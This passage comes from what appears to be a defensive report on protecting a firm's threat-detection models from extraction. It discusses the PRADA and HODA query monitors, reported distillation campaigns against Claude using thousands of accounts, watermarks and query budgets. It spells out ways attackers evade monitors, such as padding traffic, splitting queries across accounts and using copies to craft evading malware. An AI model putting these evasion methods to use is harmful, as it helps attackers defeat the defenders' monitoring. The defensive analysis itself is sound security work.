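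The comparison with ordinary extraction is less convincing. Without explanations, a copy of the income model reached only 81.28% agreement with the original after 8,059 queries. Its accuracy was 76.06%, and neither figure changed when the attacker knew the model's design. About 76% of the people in that dataset earned $50,000 or less, so the copy had probably learned to predict that for everyone. The credit results show the same pattern. The study therefore doesn't show how many queries explanations save compared with a competent attack that doesn't use them.

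If this reading is right, 81% is also the score to beat in the other experiments on the income model.

| What the attacker knows about the data | Agreement after 250 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Has records from the same population | 92% | 94–95% |
| Knows how common each value is, but not how values combine | 89–90% | 93–94% |
| Knows only which values are possible | 83–84% | 84–86% |

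A copy built by an attacker with no knowledge of the data did only slightly better than one that always gave the same answer. This gives the firm an advantage against strangers, who have never seen its alerts. Intruders who can read the logs are closer to the attacker in the first row.

None of these models was a security tool. The closest evidence from security comes from AVHunter, which evaded antivirus products after finding the parts of a file that decide the verdict. If a product named those parts in its explanations, an attacker would not need to query it to find them.

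Aïvodji and colleagues distinguish explanations that help experts find faults in a model from those that justify a decision to the person it affects. The firm can use this distinction to show different people different explanations.

| Who receives the answer | What they see | What the restriction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Verdict, score, reasons and related alerts | Nothing, but their accounts need strong protection |
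| Employees who report mail | Verdict and what to do with the message | They learn less about how to recognise the next one |
| Outsiders whose mail the filter blocks | A standard notice and a contact address | Honest senders have to ask a person for help |
| Managers | Monthly or weekly totals | They have to ask an analyst about single cases |

The argument for separate views is inferred from the two studies, neither of which tested them. The Proofpoint case also supports separate views, because the scores in the mail headers made the copy possible and recipients did not need those scores.

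### When the answer arrives

Delay works best against an attacker who needs each answer before choosing the next query. The ten-query search for a threshold could take minutes with immediate answers and ten days if the firm replied once a day. Delay does little against an attacker who can send all the queries at once, as the one in the counterfactual study could.

The firm can quarantine a reported message immediately and send its answer later. This protects employees while they wait, but a genuine invoice may stay in quarantine until the afternoon.

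Since an analyst labels every reported message, the reply could give the analyst's verdict instead of the model's. The attacker would then learn the analysts' verdicts, and a surrogate trained on them would not pick up the model's own mistakes. This works only if analysts decide before they see the model's verdict, because otherwise they may repeat it.

### Monitoring queries for signs of copying

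PRADA, the monitor in the paper by Juuti and colleagues, measures the distance between each of a user's queries and the most similar earlier one that received the same answer. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary queries, but they form clusters when an attacker generates inputs by changing earlier ones in fixed steps.

After a user has sent 100 queries, PRADA removes extreme values and calculates the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

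W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the average distance and the constants aᵢ come from what a bell curve would produce. W is close to 1 for a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm if it falls below a chosen threshold.

On the digit classifier, PRADA caught two attacks after 120 to 140 queries with no false alarms. It took 5,560 queries to catch a third, which was slow to copy the model. On the road-sign classifier, it missed one attack until the researchers tightened the threshold. The tighter threshold caused many false alarms when a simulated car sent a series of photographs of the same sign as it approached. The firm's alerts also come in series, such as the nightly backup alert, so the firm would probably have the same problem.

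HODA, the monitor developed by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, relies on how early in training a model settles on its answer. The owner saves copies of the model at several points during training and runs each query through all of them. If five saved copies of a detector answered "harmless, malicious, harmless, harmless, harmless", the input would have a hardness of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, because the answer stayed the same from the third copy onwards. Inputs unlike the training data tend to be hard. HODA counts how many of a user's queries fall at each level of hardness, and compares the counts with those for ordinary inputs using

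1 − correlation.

HODA treats the user as an attacker if the result exceeds the largest value found in samples of ordinary inputs. HODA's developers compared it with PRADA on the ten-class photo model.

| Monitor | Queries watched | Attacks with artificial inputs caught | Attacks with other people's photographs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| PRADA | 500 | 94–97% | 2–4% | 0.05% |
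| HODA, five saved copies | 100 | 100% | 94% | 0.01% |
| HODA, eleven saved copies | 100 | 100% | 100% | 0.02% |

PRADA missed most attacks that used real photographs because the attackers had not generated the images in steps. HODA caught these attacks because the photographs differed from the model's training data. It also caught at least 97% of attacks after 50 queries on models that the researchers had fine-tuned from a general image classifier.

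The firm could try HODA with little computation by saving its triage adapter at five points in training and running each of the 1,090 daily alerts through all five. But the published tests used image models with at least ten classes, and hardness may vary less in a model with only two verdicts. The simulated honest users in those tests also sent images from the same source as the ordinary samples, whereas an analyst at the firm investigating an unfamiliar attack would have good reason to send unusual queries.

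An attacker can make copying look ordinary by adding harmless queries. Juuti and colleagues calculated that evading PRADA would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one, and they failed to create suitable ones themselves. If an attacker facing HODA fills 90% of the traffic with ordinary inputs, copying takes ten times as many queries. HODA could still detect most such attacks by examining more queries, but it missed those that used other people's photographs against the ten-class model, even after 4,000 queries. An intruder who reports the firm's real mail would need no extra queries, because those reports would look ordinary.

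Both monitors analyse each account separately, so an attacker can also split the queries among many accounts. Aïvodji and colleagues add that an attack with a few hundred queries, all chosen in advance, gives a monitor very little to detect.

When a monitor raises an alarm, Juuti and colleagues suggest giving the suspect the second or third most likely answer to spoil the copy. A detector with only two verdicts would then return the opposite of its real answer, so the firm might tell an innocent employee that a phishing message is safe. Blocking the account or asking the user to log in again carries less risk.

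### Copying through thousands of accounts

In 2026, AI companies reported that competitors had used the methods that weaken these monitors. The reports concern general language models, which competitors copied by training their own models on the answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits.

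Later reports gave higher figures. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* (2026) reported that in June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges over about 25,000 accounts to Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reported that by September, Anthropic had counted 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of almost three million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. These are one company's accusations against its competitors. China has publicly rejected such claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

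The number of requests per account varied widely. At its peak, Alibaba averaged about 860 exchanges per account in a day, which a simple limit could catch. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Moonshot sent nearly 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is an average of about 56 per account, below the 100 requests an account must send before PRADA starts testing it.

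Anthropic found model extraction campaigns by linking accounts through shared payment methods, coordinated timing, internet addresses and repetitive requests. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its extraction requests with those of unrelated customers.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had left copiers with 90% to 99% less data. The measures mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which copiers value most. Giving outsiders a detector's verdict without its reasons is the same approach. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists controls on moving Claude's reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for persistent offenders.

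CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the measures forced some developers to update their software, that the filters can block legitimate requests in under 0.1% of cases, and that Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue. The company also says it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, based only on the copying it can recognise.

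According to CNN Chile, when the defences made Anthropic's newest model harder to copy, Zhipu, another Chinese company, switched to copying an older Claude model and a competitor's model. A vendor that restricts answers from its latest detector should therefore also restrict or retire older versions. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers have also bought records of other people's conversations with the models, and query limits can't prevent that. For the firm, the equivalent records are its old tickets, which pair each alert with a verdict.

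A limit per account protects the firm more than it protects a public service. An intruder at the firm has to break into each mailbox, whereas strangers can open accounts with Anthropic using false identities and stolen cards. But copying a detector may take thousands of answers rather than millions, so the firm might never see the high volume that exposed these campaigns.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

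A watermark is an unusual behaviour that the owner builds into a model in the hope that any copy will inherit it. For example, a detector could be trained to give a few odd files the wrong verdict. A fingerprint needs no change to the model. The owner lists inputs on which the model already gives unusual answers, then checks whether a suspect model gives the same ones. If an unrelated model had a one-in-ten chance of matching each answer independently, its chance of matching ten answers would be one in ten billion. But real detectors often make the same mistakes, so the owner should first test the list on several unrelated products.

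Watermarks and fingerprints can help prove that a model was copied, but they don't prevent copying, and the owner must be able to query the suspect model. As Aïvodji and colleagues point out, a watermark is of little use against someone who keeps the copy private, and an intruder who uses a copy to practise evasion has no reason to publish it. A vendor might use a fingerprint to show that a competitor copied its model. The firm should avoid watermarks, because they rely on deliberately wrong verdicts, which are small backdoors in the detector.

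### Changing the model or using several

Replacing a model regularly makes old answers less useful to a copier, but only to the extent that the new model's verdicts differ. AVHunter's copies lost little agreement on old files over seven months. A copier can also switch to querying the new model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

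An owner can also combine several different models. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues describe earlier work where such a group gives inconsistent answers to inputs unlike its training data, which leaves a surrogate trained on those answers with no smooth pattern to learn. Answers to ordinary inputs are unaffected, so the method protects against outsiders who lack data similar to the training data, but not against an intruder who has the firm's own mail.

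The firm could instead have one of several models answer each query. If it chooses the model at random, the same alert may get different verdicts, which would confuse analysts and let an attacker find the disagreements by repeating queries. The firm can avoid this by using a secret calculation on the alert to choose the model. An attacker's copy will still learn any weakness that all the models share.

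### Limiting the harm from a copy

All these restrictions delay copying. The firm should also assume that someone will eventually have a copy, and make sure that getting past one model isn't enough to avoid detection.

The firm could add a second detector with different weaknesses. If malware prepared on a copy gets past the original 84% of the time, the overall success rate falls to about 8% when 10% of those files also pass the second detector, but only to about 76% when 90% do. Buying from another vendor doesn't guarantee that few files will pass both, since Rigaki and Garcia found that malware prepared on free classifiers also got past commercial products. Two adapters on the same base model are even less likely to fail independently. A better second detector for the triage model would use different evidence, such as what a program did on the receiving computer. The firm can estimate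 the benefit by collecting inputs that fool one detector and running them through the other.

The firm could then close an alert only if the triage model and the second detector agree. If the second detector disagreed on 5% of the 902 alerts that the triage model closes each day, analysts would have 45 more to review, which would take almost four hours.

For the same effort, analysts could review a random 5% of the closed alerts. The attacker's copy can predict which alerts the model will close but not which ones a person will check. If an intrusion causes ten alerts and the model closes them all, the chance that an analyst sees at least one is

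1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

This gives less protection than a good second detector but works even if every model has the same weakness. It helps against intruders who trigger many alerts but does little against an intruder who triggers only one.

### A query budget for the firm

A query budget sets out how many answers an attacker could collect through each channel. Suppose employees report a total of 60 messages a day, or about one per employee per month. A limit of ten automatic verdicts per mailbox per month would affect almost nobody. Reports beyond the limit would still reach the analysts, but the employee would receive only an acknowledgement.

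Each of the six analysts reviews about 31 alerts a day, or 39 with the random checks. A limit of 60 leaves some room, and a colleague could raise it during an incident. The table compares these limits with two figures from earlier experiments, about 1,000 answers to carry out an evasion attack and 4,000 to copy an antivirus product. Attacks on the firm's own models could take more or fewer.

| Channel | Answers per month | Time to 1,000 | Time to 4,000 |
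|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic replies to ten mailboxes, no limit | 1,500 | 20 days | 80 days |
| The same, with ten replies per mailbox per month | 100 | 10 months | 40 months |
| One analyst's account, no limit | 33,000 | 1 day | 4 days |
| The same, with 60 alerts per day | 1,800 | 17 days | 67 days |
| Watching how the firm reacts, five attempts per day | 150 | 7 months | 27 months |
| A stolen adapter | Unlimited | No wait | No wait |

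The limit on automatic replies works well because the firm also retrains its model every month, so an intruder with ten mailboxes gets only 100 answers from any one model. An intruder with 100 mailboxes would get 1,000, so the firm should also count near-identical reports from different mailboxes together and stop sending verdicts after the third.

The analysts' accounts remain a weak point. An intruder could collect 1,800 answers from one model before the next retraining, and a much lower limit would interfere with the analysts' work. Stronger logins and a record of who opened which alerts would help more than lowering the limit.

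The firm cannot limit queries to a stolen adapter, because the attacker runs it on another computer with the same open-weight base model. Before setting any of the other limits, the firm should let only a few engineers and the server running the triage model read the adapter file and its backups.
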